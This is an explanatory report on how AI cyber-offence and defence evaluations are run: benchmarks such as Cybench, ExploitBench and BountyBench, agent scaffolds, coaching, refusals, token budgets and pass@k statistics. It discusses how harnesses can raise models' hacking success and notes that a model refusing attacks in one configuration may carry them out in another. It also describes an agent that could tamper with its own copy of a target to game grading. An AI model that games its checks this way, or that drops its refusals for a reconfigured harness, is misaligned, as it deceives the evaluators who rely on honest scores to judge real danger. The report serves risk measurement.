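AISI's engineers checked the findings against the code and the running system. They could tell which reported flaws were real, but not what share of all the flaws the models had found, because nobody had a complete list. The exercise therefore produced repairs but no score. It also measured the burden of false alarms, which a benchmark misses if it rewards correct findings without penalizing wrong ones. DARPA's contest did deduct points for wrong submissions.

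### Do models attack better than they defend?

Jacobs's article presents Simbian's results as evidence that models are good at attack and poor at defence. But the benchmark has no attack tasks, so the comparison relies on other people's attack tests, which used different systems, budgets and scaffolds.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) made a closer comparison by running attack and defence tasks in the same basic scaffold, mostly with a limit of $2.10 per run. The attack tasks were 39 of Cybench's puzzles. The defence tasks were 31 questions from BOTS v1, a training contest by the software company Splunk in which players investigate two attacks by searching logs. Each model tried each task three times.

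| Model | Attack: Cybench | Attack runs refused | Defence: BOTS points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 10 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 117 | 88.4% |

Five of the seven models scored higher on defence than on attack, but refusals explain much of the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol found the flag in all 11 runs that it didn't refuse, and Terra did so in 77 of 78. Among the models that rarely refused, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash did better at attack, and Claude Opus 4.8 did better at defence.

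The defence scores may also be too high. Splunk published the contest in 2017, and some models could still answer many of the questions when Kassianik and colleagues took away the search tools. For 23 of the 31 questions, the agent also received findings from earlier in the investigation. So even with equal budgets, the two columns don't show which kind of work is harder for a model.

DeepSeek v4 Flash gained more from a larger budget on attack than on defence. Raising its spending limit from $0.80 to $2.10 increased its Cybench score from 76.1% to 86.4%, while doubling its limit on the defence questions, from $2.10 to $4.20, added less than one point. The strongest models got nearly all of their defence points within about 20 tool calls, while DeepSeek made more than 100 and scored lower. Comparing attack and defence under a generous budget may therefore favour attack.

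BountyBench gives the fairest comparison of exploiting and patching, because both tasks start from a known flaw in the same system and allow the same number of attempts. Commercial coding agents were clearly better at patching than exploiting, but agents using the custom scaffold showed no consistent advantage. CyberBench also tests both, but its patch tasks include a crash report while its attack tasks give no description of the flaw, so even separate scores for the two could not be compared fairly.

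The results better fit a distinction between tasks that point a model to something definite, such as a known flaw or a specific question, and tasks that require searching a large amount of material without knowing what is there. Models do well on the first kind and worse on the second, whether they are attacking or defending. In 2025, BountyBench's agents exploited between about a sixth and two thirds of the flaws they were told about, but found at most an eighth of them unaided. The gap may be closing for code, since the best agents on CWE-bench now find and repair about two thirds of its flaws without being told what they are. The low scores on logs come from models current in April 2026, and testing newer models on the same records would show whether they have improved as much.

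## How does a model operate a computer through text?

All the agents in these tests, whether they attack or defend, repeat a cycle of writing a command and reading the result. The details of the cycle matter because a model capable of solving a task can still fail to enter its commands correctly. In 2024, GPT-4o solved seven of Cybench's 40 tasks with one way of entering commands and four with another.

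### One turn of the loop

The Cybench paper (Zhang et al.) describes the cycle with three equations. At turn t, the agent's memory mₜ is the text the model is about to read. The environment is in state sₜ₋₁, left by the previous turn.

1. **Act:** rₜ, aₜ = Act(mₜ). The model reads the memory and writes a response rₜ, which contains an action aₜ.
2. **Execute:** sₜ, oₜ = Execute(sₜ₋₁, aₜ). The scaffold carries out the action, which may change the environment, and collects the output as an observation oₜ.
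3. **Update:** mₜ₊₁ = Update(mₜ, rₜ, oₜ). The scaffold uses the old memory, the response and the observation to build the memory for the next turn.

Suppose an agent is starting work on a copy of the library kiosk. Its first memory, m₁, contains only the prompt, which gives the goal and some instructions. The model writes that it should find out which files it has, and ends its response with `ls`, a command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs `ls` in the container and gets back three names, `kiosk.c`, `members.db` and `notes.txt`, which are the observation o₁. Listing files doesn't change the state, so s₁ is the same as s₀, but creating a file would have changed it. The scaffold then adds the response and the three names to the prompt to make m₂. The model keeps nothing between turns, so it can refer to `kiosk.c` on the second turn only because the name is in m₂.

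In Cybench's standard scaffold, a response has five parts: a reflection on the last observation, a plan, a thought about what to do next, a log of the commands so far, and the action. Zhang and colleagues based this format partly on ReAct, a widely used design in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions.

### Ways of passing a command

The scaffold has to find the command inside the response. In Cybench, the model writes "Command:" before a command or "Answer:" before its solution, and the scaffold looks for those labels. This works with any text-generating model that keeps to the format. The scaffold passes whatever follows "Command:" to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. If the model adds an explanation after the command, the shell tries to run that too. Cybench's prompt therefore specifies a command that is "pure, concrete, and executable".

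Newer scaffolds generally use structured tool calls. The model gets a list of tools with each one's name, description and required inputs. To use a tool, it writes the tool's name and inputs in a fixed, machine-readable form. This form separates the command from any explanation the model writes, and lets the scaffold reject a call with a missing input before running it.

Both formats can carry the same shell commands. Separately, scaffolds differ in whether the shell stays open between turns. With one-shot commands, the scaffold starts a command, waits for it to finish and returns the output. With a persistent terminal, a program the agent starts on one turn can still be running on the next.

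### Programs that wait for input

One-shot commands work for tools like `ls` that finish by themselves, but many security tools need more input while they run. A debugger, for example, pauses a running program so that the user can inspect its memory, let it run a little further and inspect it again. Someone using a debugger on the kiosk might stop the program just after it stores the card number, look at the record of fines, and then decide what to check next based on what it shows. A one-shot scaffold would wait for the debugger to finish while the debugger waited for its next instruction, until a time limit ended the command. The same problem occurs with a connection to a remote server that shows a menu and waits for a choice.

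An agent can get around this by sending all its instructions at once, or by writing a small program that handles the exchange. Either way, it has to plan for responses it hasn't seen yet, which was difficult for early models. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) reports that models had many difficulties with the "static" command lines of earlier contest benchmarks. The paper adds interactive command lines, along with hints based on the models' common mistakes with particular tools. The agent receives the hints for a tool when it calls that tool.

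EnIGMA, a scaffold by Abramovich and colleagues, has separate commands for communicating with servers and for using a debugger. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) lists several of them. One opens a connection to a server, and another sends a line of text over it. A third adds a breakpoint, a place where the debugger should pause the program. Because the session stays open, the agent can read each reply before it decides what to send next. However, the CTF-Dojo team, which gave models a simulated version of EnIGMA's interface, warned that the models might not use the special tools regularly.

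### Four scaffolds compared in 2024

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of a persistent terminal on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two of the best models of the time. They compared four scaffolds:

- **Structured bash**, the standard scaffold, has the five-part response and one-shot commands.
- **Action-only** drops everything from the response except the action.
- **Pseudoterminal** keeps the five parts but sends the model's keystrokes to a terminal that stays open.
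- **Web search** adds the option of searching the internet.

The table gives unguided scores on the 40 tasks. A task counted as solved if any of the model's three attempts succeeded, so GPT-4o's 17.5% with the standard scaffold is higher than the 12.5% it scored with a single attempt.

| Scaffold | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Structured bash | 17.5% (7 tasks) | 17.5% (7 tasks) |
| Action-only | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |
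| Pseudoterminal | 20.0% (8) | 10.0% (4) |
| Web search | 20.0% (8) | 15.0% (6) |

Claude solved only one more task with the pseudoterminal, which could easily be luck. When the researchers guided it with subtasks, it solved 11 tasks with the pseudoterminal and 7 without, and the 11 included one that had taken the fastest human team over two hours. In the recorded runs, Claude also used the terminal well. In one, it noticed that a search of the network was taking too long, pressed Ctrl+C to stop it, and started a narrower one. The standard scaffold has no equivalent of Ctrl+C, and an agent using that scaffold on the same task never connected to the server.

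GPT-4o's drop from seven tasks to four is also small, but the records suggest a cause. In a pseudoterminal, a command runs only when the model also sends a newline, the equivalent of pressing Enter, and GPT-4o often left it out. In one run, it saw no output, concluded that the terminal was broken, and took eight more turns to send a newline, then began leaving it out again. The mistake used up more than half of the 15 turns allowed. GPT-4o's low score therefore reflects both how well it handled the terminal and how well it could hack.

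Zhang and colleagues concluded that extra options help a model that uses them thoughtfully but can hinder one that doesn't. The same applies to web search. In one run, Claude looked up how to communicate with a network service from Python, then wrote a script to do it. The script avoided the limits of running each command separately without a persistent terminal.

The action-only results suggest that written reasoning helped too. In one task, the flag was hidden in several pieces. With the standard scaffold, GPT-4o noted that the text it had found looked like part of a flag, and it went on to solve the task. In all three action-only attempts, it submitted the first piece as the whole answer. Many current models reason at length before they act even when the scaffold doesn't require it, so a 2026 version of this comparison might show a smaller difference.

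### Cut output and short memories

Everything the agent learns has to fit into the model's context window, the most text a model can read at once. A single command, such as one that prints a whole database, could fill it, so scaffolds cut long outputs. Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench cuts the output of each command to 2,000 characters, about 300 words of English, and stops any command that runs longer than 60 seconds. An agent can't read through V8's source code at that rate, so it has to search for particular names and print a few lines around each result.

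Even short outputs add up, because the model rereads its memory on every turn. Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens and the scaffold keeps everything. Over 300 turns, the model reads about 45 million tokens (1,000 × 300 × 299 / 2), not counting the prompt. If the scaffold keeps only the last three turns, the model reads less than a million. Developers often charge less for text that a model has recently processed. Lee and Brumley lost this discount when they used an intermediary service, and halved their costs by connecting to the developers directly.

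Cybench's scaffold kept only the prompt and the last three exchanges in memory. In the kiosk example, the list of files from turn 1 would be there on turns 2, 3 and 4, and gone on turn 5. The plan and the log partly make up for this because the model copies them from one response to the next, so a line such as "`ls` showed three files" can stay in memory after the output it describes is gone. Action-only agents had no plan or log, and Zhang and colleagues saw them repeat commands without building on the earlier results.

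To test whether the short memory lowered Cybench's scores, Zhang and colleagues reran the benchmark with the full history, raising the limit on the text each model could read per turn from 6,000 tokens to about 126,000 or more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six tasks with the full history and seven without it, while GPT-4o solved five both times. Each model had only one attempt per task, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. The runs were also only 15 turns long, so the models had little to forget, whereas an agent in a cyber range may need a password that it found hundreds of turns earlier.

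For such long runs, evaluators use compaction, in which the model replaces older parts of the memory with a summary. The agent can continue for much longer than its context window would otherwise allow, but it loses any detail that isn't in the summary. If the model writes "found a staff password" in the summary without including the password, the agent has to find it again.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes contest runs of up to 50 million tokens in which the UK's AISI used compaction. Irregular did something similar in runs of up to 1,000 turns. Both found that recent models kept solving more tasks as their budgets grew. AISI couldn't say exactly how much of this was due to the scaffold and how much to the models. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of scaffold, so compaction alone can't explain the improvement.

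ExploitBench's main test used no compaction, and Lee and Brumley saw no sign that the lack of it stopped the weaker models. The test's limit on output probably helped, since 300 outputs of 2,000 characters come to roughly 150,000 tokens at about four characters per token. That leaves some room in a large context window for the model's own writing.

### ExploitBench's six tools

The Cybench comparison shows why a test of several models needs to keep the interface the same. Lee and Brumley gave all nine models the same six tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for models to connect to outside software. A small server inside each container provides the tools, and a separate program outside the container runs the loop.

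| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| `setup` | Returns the task, the location of the working folder and the exact settings that the grader uses |
| `exec` | Runs a shell command |
| `list_directory` | Lists the files in a folder |
| `read_file` | Returns the contents of a file |
| `write_file` | Saves a file in the working folder |
| `grade` | Tests a file that the agent submits and returns the flags it earned |

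The first five tools are for exploring, and only `grade` affects the score. While exploring, the agent can change V8's source code, rebuild it with extra messages that show what it is doing, and run it in a debugger, as researchers do when they study a flaw. But the agent could also change its copy of V8 to make it easier to attack. In the kiosk example, it could delete the check for fines from its own copy and then borrow a book. `grade` therefore runs the submission on separate, untouched copies of V8, so changes to the agent's own copy can't earn it points.

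The agent can call `grade` any number of times and keeps every flag it earns, so it can work on one part of an attack at a time without preserving the earlier parts in each new submission. `grade` reports only which flags the submission earned, with no error messages, so that repeated calls don't reveal the answers.

`exec` runs one-shot commands, so an agent can't leave a debugger open and come back to it. Claude Mythos Preview still built working exploits for many of the flaws. A persistent terminal may matter less for strong models, perhaps because they are better at writing debugger instructions in advance.

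Even with identical tools, some models may get more done in a turn than others. A turn is supposed to include only one tool call, but Lee and Brumley's prompt also tells models to make several independent calls in a single response. If such a response counts as one turn, a model that follows this instruction can do more within the turn limit.

### What evaluators used in 2026

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes the fairly simple loop that AISI uses, a ReAct-style agent that runs in Inspect, the institute's own agent framework. For tasks that involve working on a computer, the agent has one tool for shell commands and another for Python. If a command takes more than 180 seconds, the scaffold stops it and returns an error, and the agent can try something else. When the memory exceeds 130,000 tokens, the model summarises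 the older part. This limit is about 65% of the smallest context window among the models tested, which leaves room for the next few turns.

Those settings come from tests in software engineering and mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues also analysed earlier results from AISI's contest tasks and The Last Ones. Both used a very similar set-up that included compaction. In The Last Ones, the agent also had Kali Linux and some extra security tools. The team kept the scaffold simple so that the results would be a lower bound that other researchers could reproduce.

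ExploitGym instead ran each model in a command-line coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI. Attackers could use these products too, so the results may be closer to what a model can do in practice. But each product has its own prompts, tools and way of managing memory, so a difference between two scores may come partly from the products.

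## Which agent frameworks run the tests, and how much do they change the score?

Some of the software around a model organises the evaluation by loading the tasks, starting the runs, enforcing the limits and recording the scores. The rest acts as the agent, assembling the text the model reads on each turn and running the commands it writes. The two parts can come from different organisations. For example, a tester can run OpenAI's Codex CLI inside Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework, then switch to Claude Code without changing the tasks or grading.

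### The parts of Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect as open-source software in May 2024 and develops it with Meridian Labs. The *Inspect* documentation lists over 200 ready-made evaluations. An agent evaluation combines five parts.

| Part | What it does | In a contest puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Holds the tasks and their correct answers | The descriptions, files and flags |
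| Solver | Produces an answer to each task | An agent that works on the puzzle over many turns |
| Tools | Let the model act | One tool for shell commands and one for Python |
| Sandbox | Isolates the computer where the tools run | A container |
| Scorer | Grades the answer | Checks whether the answer contains the flag |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* defines a test on InterCode-CTF's school-level puzzles in about two dozen lines of code, not counting the code that loads the puzzles. Two of the test's settings could easily change the score. The agent may submit up to three answers, so a run can still succeed after two wrong guesses. The run also ends after 30 messages, or about 14 turns if each turn adds one message from the model and one with the tool output.

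Testers compare agents in Inspect by swapping the solver. The solver can send an exam question to the model just once, but for a puzzle it is usually an agent. Inspect includes an agent, and an add-on package lets testers use Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI as the solver instead. These products use the model under test by default, so a tester can change the agent without changing the model, or the reverse, and can run Claude Code with an OpenAI model, for example.

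The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also wrote its own sandbox plugins because existing sandboxes were too limited. It said some could run Python code safely but gave the agent no access to files or the internet.

The evaluation software itself can affect a score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) lists a fix, released on 31 October, for how Inspect handles an outside agent that reaches its limit while running in the sandbox. Inspect now stops only that agent instead of ending the whole attempt at the task. Two tests with identical settings but different versions of Inspect could therefore stop at different points, so a careful report of a score includes the version.

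### One loop or a team

Inspect's own agent follows ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), a 2023 design by Yao and colleagues in which a model alternates between writing out its reasoning and issuing commands. On the library kiosk, the model might write that the code never checks the length of a card number, then try a nine-digit number. After seeing nothing unusual, it might write that the extra digit has probably landed in the record of fines. Each thought stays in the memory and can shape the next command. A plain ReAct agent has one model and one memory, and the scaffold doesn't impose a plan of attack.

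Many published security agents add more structure. Katherine Li points out in a Stanford student paper that several of them use ordinary models with no further training, so any improvement comes from how they organise memory, divide up tasks and guide the model's reasoning.

PentestGPT, which Deng, Liu and colleagues presented in August 2024, separates planning from writing commands. A planner keeps a tree of tasks, a second part turns the next task into specific commands, and a third condenses the output before it goes back to the planner. In the original version, a person carried out the commands. The tree compensates for short memory by preserving the plan after the details of early steps are gone. However, Lee and Brumley cite tests in which PentestGPT could not complete attacks across several machines in a network, even with 2025 models.

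D-CIPHER divides the work among several agents. A planner breaks the puzzle into smaller jobs and gives each one to an executor, which runs the commands and reports back. Before they start, another agent can look at the puzzle and write the opening instructions, a step called auto-prompting. An executor can do its job without reading the whole history, but, as with compaction, its report may leave out something the planner needs.

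CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is a framework from Alias Robotics, which also makes the alias2-mini model. Users can choose the model and how the agents are arranged. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) used CAI to run several models on 23 basic contest puzzles in Kali Linux. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% and the company's own alias1 solved 67%, so a score for CAI means little unless the model is named.

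Model developers' own command-line agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, are made for programmers and have no built-in plan for a cyberattack. They can still change security scores a lot, as Codex CLI did for o3's patching results on BountyBench.

To measure how much an agent framework changes the score, researchers have to change the framework and keep everything else the same. *CyberEvolver* (2026) compares published scores on NYU CTF Bench, starting with GPT-4's 5% in 2024, but the later papers used different models, some of them specially trained, and one of the scores counts a puzzle as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. A rise from one paper to the next could therefore come from the model, the framework or the scoring rule.

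### Better tools, worse advice

*Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (2026) compares ten models from seven developers on all 200 NYU CTF Bench tasks, using the D-CIPHER framework. Claude Opus 4.5 solved the most tasks (59%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (52%).

The researchers also varied the agents' operating system. The success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher on Kali Linux, which comes with more than 100 security tools installed, than on Ubuntu, a general-purpose version of Linux. That difference equals 19 of the 200 tasks and is larger than the gap between the top two models, so testing Gemini 3 Pro on Kali and Claude Opus 4.5 on Ubuntu could easily have reversed their ranking.

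Advice helped the agents less than tools did. Auto-prompting and tips for each category of puzzle often lowered the scores of agents that already had a well-equipped computer. Using different models for the planner and the executors didn't help either, and pairing a stronger model with a weaker one did worse than using a single model in both roles. All of these comparisons were made within D-CIPHER, so they don't show whether a plain ReAct agent would have done as well.

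According to the study, its scores also partly reflect how well each model works with the agent's tools and with the connection to the model developer's servers.

### ExploitBench with and without coaching

Lee and Brumley tested the effect of the scaffold on much harder tasks, the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8. They used three conditions, with 2,337 runs in total:

- **Standard:** a simple loop with the same six tools for every model and no advice during the run.
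- **Coaching:** the same loop, plus a message when the model has gone 50 turns without submitting anything for grading, has used 75% of its turns, or has stopped early.
- **Vendor command line:** the developer's own agent replaces the loop. They tried this only with GPT-5.5, in Codex CLI.

They added the coaching because some models had been stopping before they reached their goal or turn limit. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached a given stage in at least one of three runs. "Memory control" is ExploitBench's middle tier, where the agent controls some of the memory inside V8's sandbox.

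| Model | Condition | Memory control | Reached memory outside the sandbox | Ran its own code | Mean cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5 | Coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex CLI | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Standard | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Coaching | 8 | 0 | 0 | $20 |
| Mythos Preview | Standard | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
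| Mythos Preview | Coaching | 37 | 27 | 16 | $299 |

At the middle tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.5 without coaching but far behind with it. Coaching added an average of half a flaw across the two models, but this average doesn't reflect its effect on either one.

Technical failures probably caused some of the drop in Gemini's score, so the drop isn't clean evidence that coaching harms the model. Connections to Google's servers failed about three times as often in the coached runs, and these failures ended runs early. Gemini even reached the faulty code on fewer flaws, 29 instead of 40, although that stage mostly requires reading the patch.

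Part of GPT-5.5's rise from 13 to 22 may come from work the model would have done anyway but not submitted. An agent earns credit only for what it submits, and one of the coaching messages asks it to submit whatever it has. This part of the gain still matters for estimating risk, because an attacker could send the same message.

In Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 20 flaws instead of 13, at a fifth of the cost. Lee and Brumley credit the saving partly to Codex CLI often ending runs on its own, which kept them short. They call the benefit of Codex CLI "real but small" because the only gain at the top of the scale was one flaw on which GPT-5.5 ran its own code. That description undersells the gain in the middle tier and the lower cost.

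No scaffold brought GPT-5.5 close to Mythos Preview, which ran its own code on 18 flaws in the standard loop. Coaching also made little difference for most of the other models. It had no effect on Claude Opus 4.7 at the middle tier, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's count from 10 to 9, and raised Kimi K2.6's from zero to three. In this experiment, the scaffold could change the ranking only among models with similar scores.

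### Small changes to prompts and tools

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects. Government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission took part in the exercise, and AISI led the security tests. The institutes ran two open models, which they call E and F, on Cybench and 79 InterCode tasks, with ten runs per task and usually up to 2.5 million tokens per run. They then changed one setting at a time.

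Extra instructions to reason step by step didn't help. Model E's average on InterCode fell from 67.5% with the ordinary prompt to 62.0% with one alternative and 62.8% with another. On Cybench it stayed between 9.0% and 10.5%. A statistical analysis of all the settings found that changing the prompt had no significant effect and that the choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect.

The same analysis found no significant effect from removing either the Python tool or the shell tools. But the institutes removed only the model's direct way of calling them. Python and the shell were still installed, so an agent without the Python tool could start Python from the shell, and one without the shell tools could run shell commands from Python. On InterCode, working around the missing Python tool multiplied Model E's token use by 13 and Model F's by 120.

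This conflicts less with the gain from Kali Linux than it first appears to. An agent that loses one of two ways to use the same program can still do much the same things, while 100 extra programs may let it do things it could not easily do before. The exercise also cannot reliably rule out modest effects, because it tried only two alternative prompts and two weak models.

Temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, did affect one model's score. On InterCode, Model E's average score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. Model F's score hardly changed, perhaps because its other settings already excluded unlikely words. The exercise's closing summary mistakenly swaps the two models.

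Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings for each model on a few representative tasks before the full test. The models may then run under different settings, but each has a similar chance to perform at its best.

### Every agent with every model

Most of these experiments change the scaffold for only one or two models, or test every model with the same one. SecRespond, for example, ran all 23 models in the OpenCode agent, so its ranking could partly reflect which models suit OpenCode.

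CyberModelArena, from the cloud security company Wiz, tests combinations of agents and models. Wang and colleagues, who made SecRespond, say it covers the full course of an attack with five categories of task. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) lists Wiz among several organisations that were designing new tests of attacking ability in July, as the old ones became too easy. *CTFusion* (2026) also pairs several agents with several models, on the older NYU CTF Bench.

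This design can separate three effects. If one agent adds ten points to every model, it is a better agent. If one model leads in every agent, it is probably the better model. If an agent helps one model and hurts another, as coaching did on ExploitBench, then no single ranking of models is right for every agent. The drawback is that testing ten models in five agents takes five times as many runs as testing them in one.

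### Booz Allen's index

Booz Allen, an American consulting firm that sells cyber services, makes the boldest claim about scaffolds. Its *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduced the Cyber Weapon Index in September, with results for 18 models. The index averages two scores out of 100. One measures how well a model finds flaws in compiled programs without the source code. The other measures how far it gets in attacking a company-style network, with and without a stolen login.

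The firm gave the models no list of tools and no extra scaffolding, to measure what they could do by themselves. A program still had to run their commands, so "bare" here means a minimal scaffold. Claude Mythos led with 80, followed by Grok 4.5 with 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 46. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13.

Booz Allen then paired Claude Sonnet with an "attack harness", a scaffold that gives the model tools and memory and helps it recover from failures. The combination "rivaled" Mythos, and the firm concluded that a harness can matter at least as much as the model.

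The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* says this closed the 67-point gap between the two index scores. But Booz Allen published no index score for Sonnet 5 with the harness, which may have helped only with the network attack. Without it, Sonnet 5 scored 0 for finding flaws and 27 for the network attack. If the harness raised the 27 to Mythos's 86 and left the 0 unchanged, the index score would be 43, which would rank fourth.

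The firm warns that a model that refuses an attack in one configuration may carry it out in another, so some of the improvement could reflect greater willingness rather than greater skill. Booz Allen (2026) also has a commercial interest in the finding, because on the day it published the index it announced a product for countering autonomous attacks, and the idea that inexpensive software makes ordinary models dangerous helps sell that product. The claim could still be true. The ExploitBench and BountyBench results show that scaffolds can have large effects, but neither comes close to showing that a scaffold can raise a weak model to the level of the strongest.

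The October update to Booz Allen's ranking, *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), expands the list to 30 models and puts Claude Opus 5 first. It still ranks models without additional scaffolding, although the firm argues that testing them in isolation understates the danger.

### The same scaffold or the strongest one?

A comparison of two models' capabilities should run both in the same simple scaffold, so that differences in prompts or tools can't explain the result. For this reason, Lee and Brumley use the standard loop for their main result and criticise ExploitGym for using only the developers' own agents.

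A fixed scaffold can still favour some models, as Cybench's pseudoterminal seemed to, and it gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone estimating how dangerous a model is needs its score in the best scaffold a capable attacker could build. Anthropic expects scaffolding to become the main difference between the most dangerous attackers and the rest, as more attackers learn to ask models for the same techniques.

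The two aims can produce different rankings from the same data. At ExploitBench's middle tier, Gemini 3.1 Pro beats GPT-5.5 by 16 to 13 in the standard loop. If each model gets the best condition that Lee and Brumley tried for it, GPT-5.5 wins by 22 to 16. The standard loop gives the better comparison of the models, since only GPT-5.5 also ran in its developer's agent. The 22 is more relevant to deciding how tightly to restrict GPT-5.5, and an attacker with more time to improve the scaffold might score even higher.

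Testers can also overstate a model's ability by searching for the strongest scaffold. If they try 20 scaffolds on the same puzzles and report the best result, that result may be due to luck, or to advice in the scaffold that suits those puzzles and few others. They can avoid this by developing the scaffold on one set of tasks and testing it on another. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), for example, split 90 InterCode puzzles into 54 for development and 36 for testing, with a similar mix of difficulty in each.

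## How do attempts, token budgets and human solve times shape the numbers?

Besides choosing a scaffold, testers decide how many times the agent may try each task and how many tokens it may use on each try. Either choice can change a score as much as a new model does. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per run, the best models of spring 2026 succeed 80% of the time at security tasks that take a human expert about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimated task length rises to about 14 hours.

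### Average success, best of several runs and pass@k

The simplest summary of repeated runs is average success, the share of runs that succeed. Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of its first 10 runs, an average success of 30%.

Testers can also report the best of several runs. By that measure, Mythos Preview fully succeeded on The Last Ones, because it finished at least one run. Adding runs can only raise this score, so it means little unless testers state how many they did.

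Pass@k builds the number into the measure. It is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each run, independently of the others, then all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. But testers don't know p. They know only that c of n runs succeeded, and using c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. McFadyen and colleagues instead use an estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021:

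pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n runs, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the share of choices with no successes.

Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them include only failed runs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. The simpler formula, 1 − (1 − p)^5, gives 83% with p estimated as 0.3. The same ten runs can be reported as 30% (pass@1), 92% (pass@5) or 100% (pass@10).

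Pass@k is the more relevant figure when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed. If a failed attempt sets off an alarm, the attacker may not get another try, so the average success rate per attempt is the better guide.

Testers calculate pass@k for each task in a benchmark and then average the results. The order matters because agents with the same average success rate can have different pass@k scores. Suppose one agent solves each of ten tasks in 3 of 10 runs, while another always solves three of the tasks and never solves the other seven. Both have an average success rate of 30%, but the first agent's pass@5 is 92% and the second's is still 30%, because more attempts don't help with tasks an agent can't solve.

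### How much can ten runs show?

A success rate from ten runs is only a rough estimate. The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many experiments, at least 95% of such ranges contain the true rate. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval is about 7% to 65%. An agent with a true rate of 7% would get three or more successes only about one time in forty, and an agent with a true rate of 65% would get three or fewer about as rarely. The 92% estimate for pass@5 is therefore also imprecise, since a true rate of 7% would make pass@5 about 30% and a rate of 65% would make it over 99%.

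A perfect record over a few runs also leaves the true success rate uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs, but an agent with a 75% success rate would do the same about 3% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate extends down to about 74%.

Comparisons between two agents are even less reliable. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, with an interval of 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the older checkpoint's interval. If both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%, their results would still differ by at least three successful runs about a quarter of the time by chance.

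Five runs on each of 71 tasks give 355 results, but these carry less information than results from 355 separate tasks would, because runs on the same task tend to succeed or fail together. AISI allows for this by resampling in two stages. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, then draws runs within each task and recalculates the result. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks and runs happened to be in the test.

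### Why do scores rise with the token budget?

An agent may run out of tokens after finding a missing length check in a library kiosk's code. With a larger token budget, it could write the attack, test it, and recover from its mistakes.

Longer tasks also need more tokens, even when the run goes well. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 contest tasks and 211 software tasks with the time a skilled person takes. The token count rose with human time as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person twice as long needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. By AISI's rule of thumb, a one-minute task needs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task needs millions and a week's work needs billions. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponents imply, since an hour is only 60 times as long as a minute, so they are best taken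 as orders of magnitude. The Last Ones fits the pattern, as no model AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure on one of them may mean that the model lacked the skill or only that it ran out of tokens.

On its contest tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is 4.6 doublings, so each one adds about 5.4 points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run, so measuring the last few points of a score takes many more tokens than measuring the earlier ones.

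### AISI's inference-compute study

McFadyen and colleagues' June 2026 study compares this effect across fields. For security, it reuses two sets of AISI results. In the first, ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 contest tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. In the second, five models attacked The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Each model had five runs per task. The budgets covered everything the model read and wrote, including its reasoning. The agents learned whether they had completed the task, as players do in a real contest, but got no hints about partial progress.

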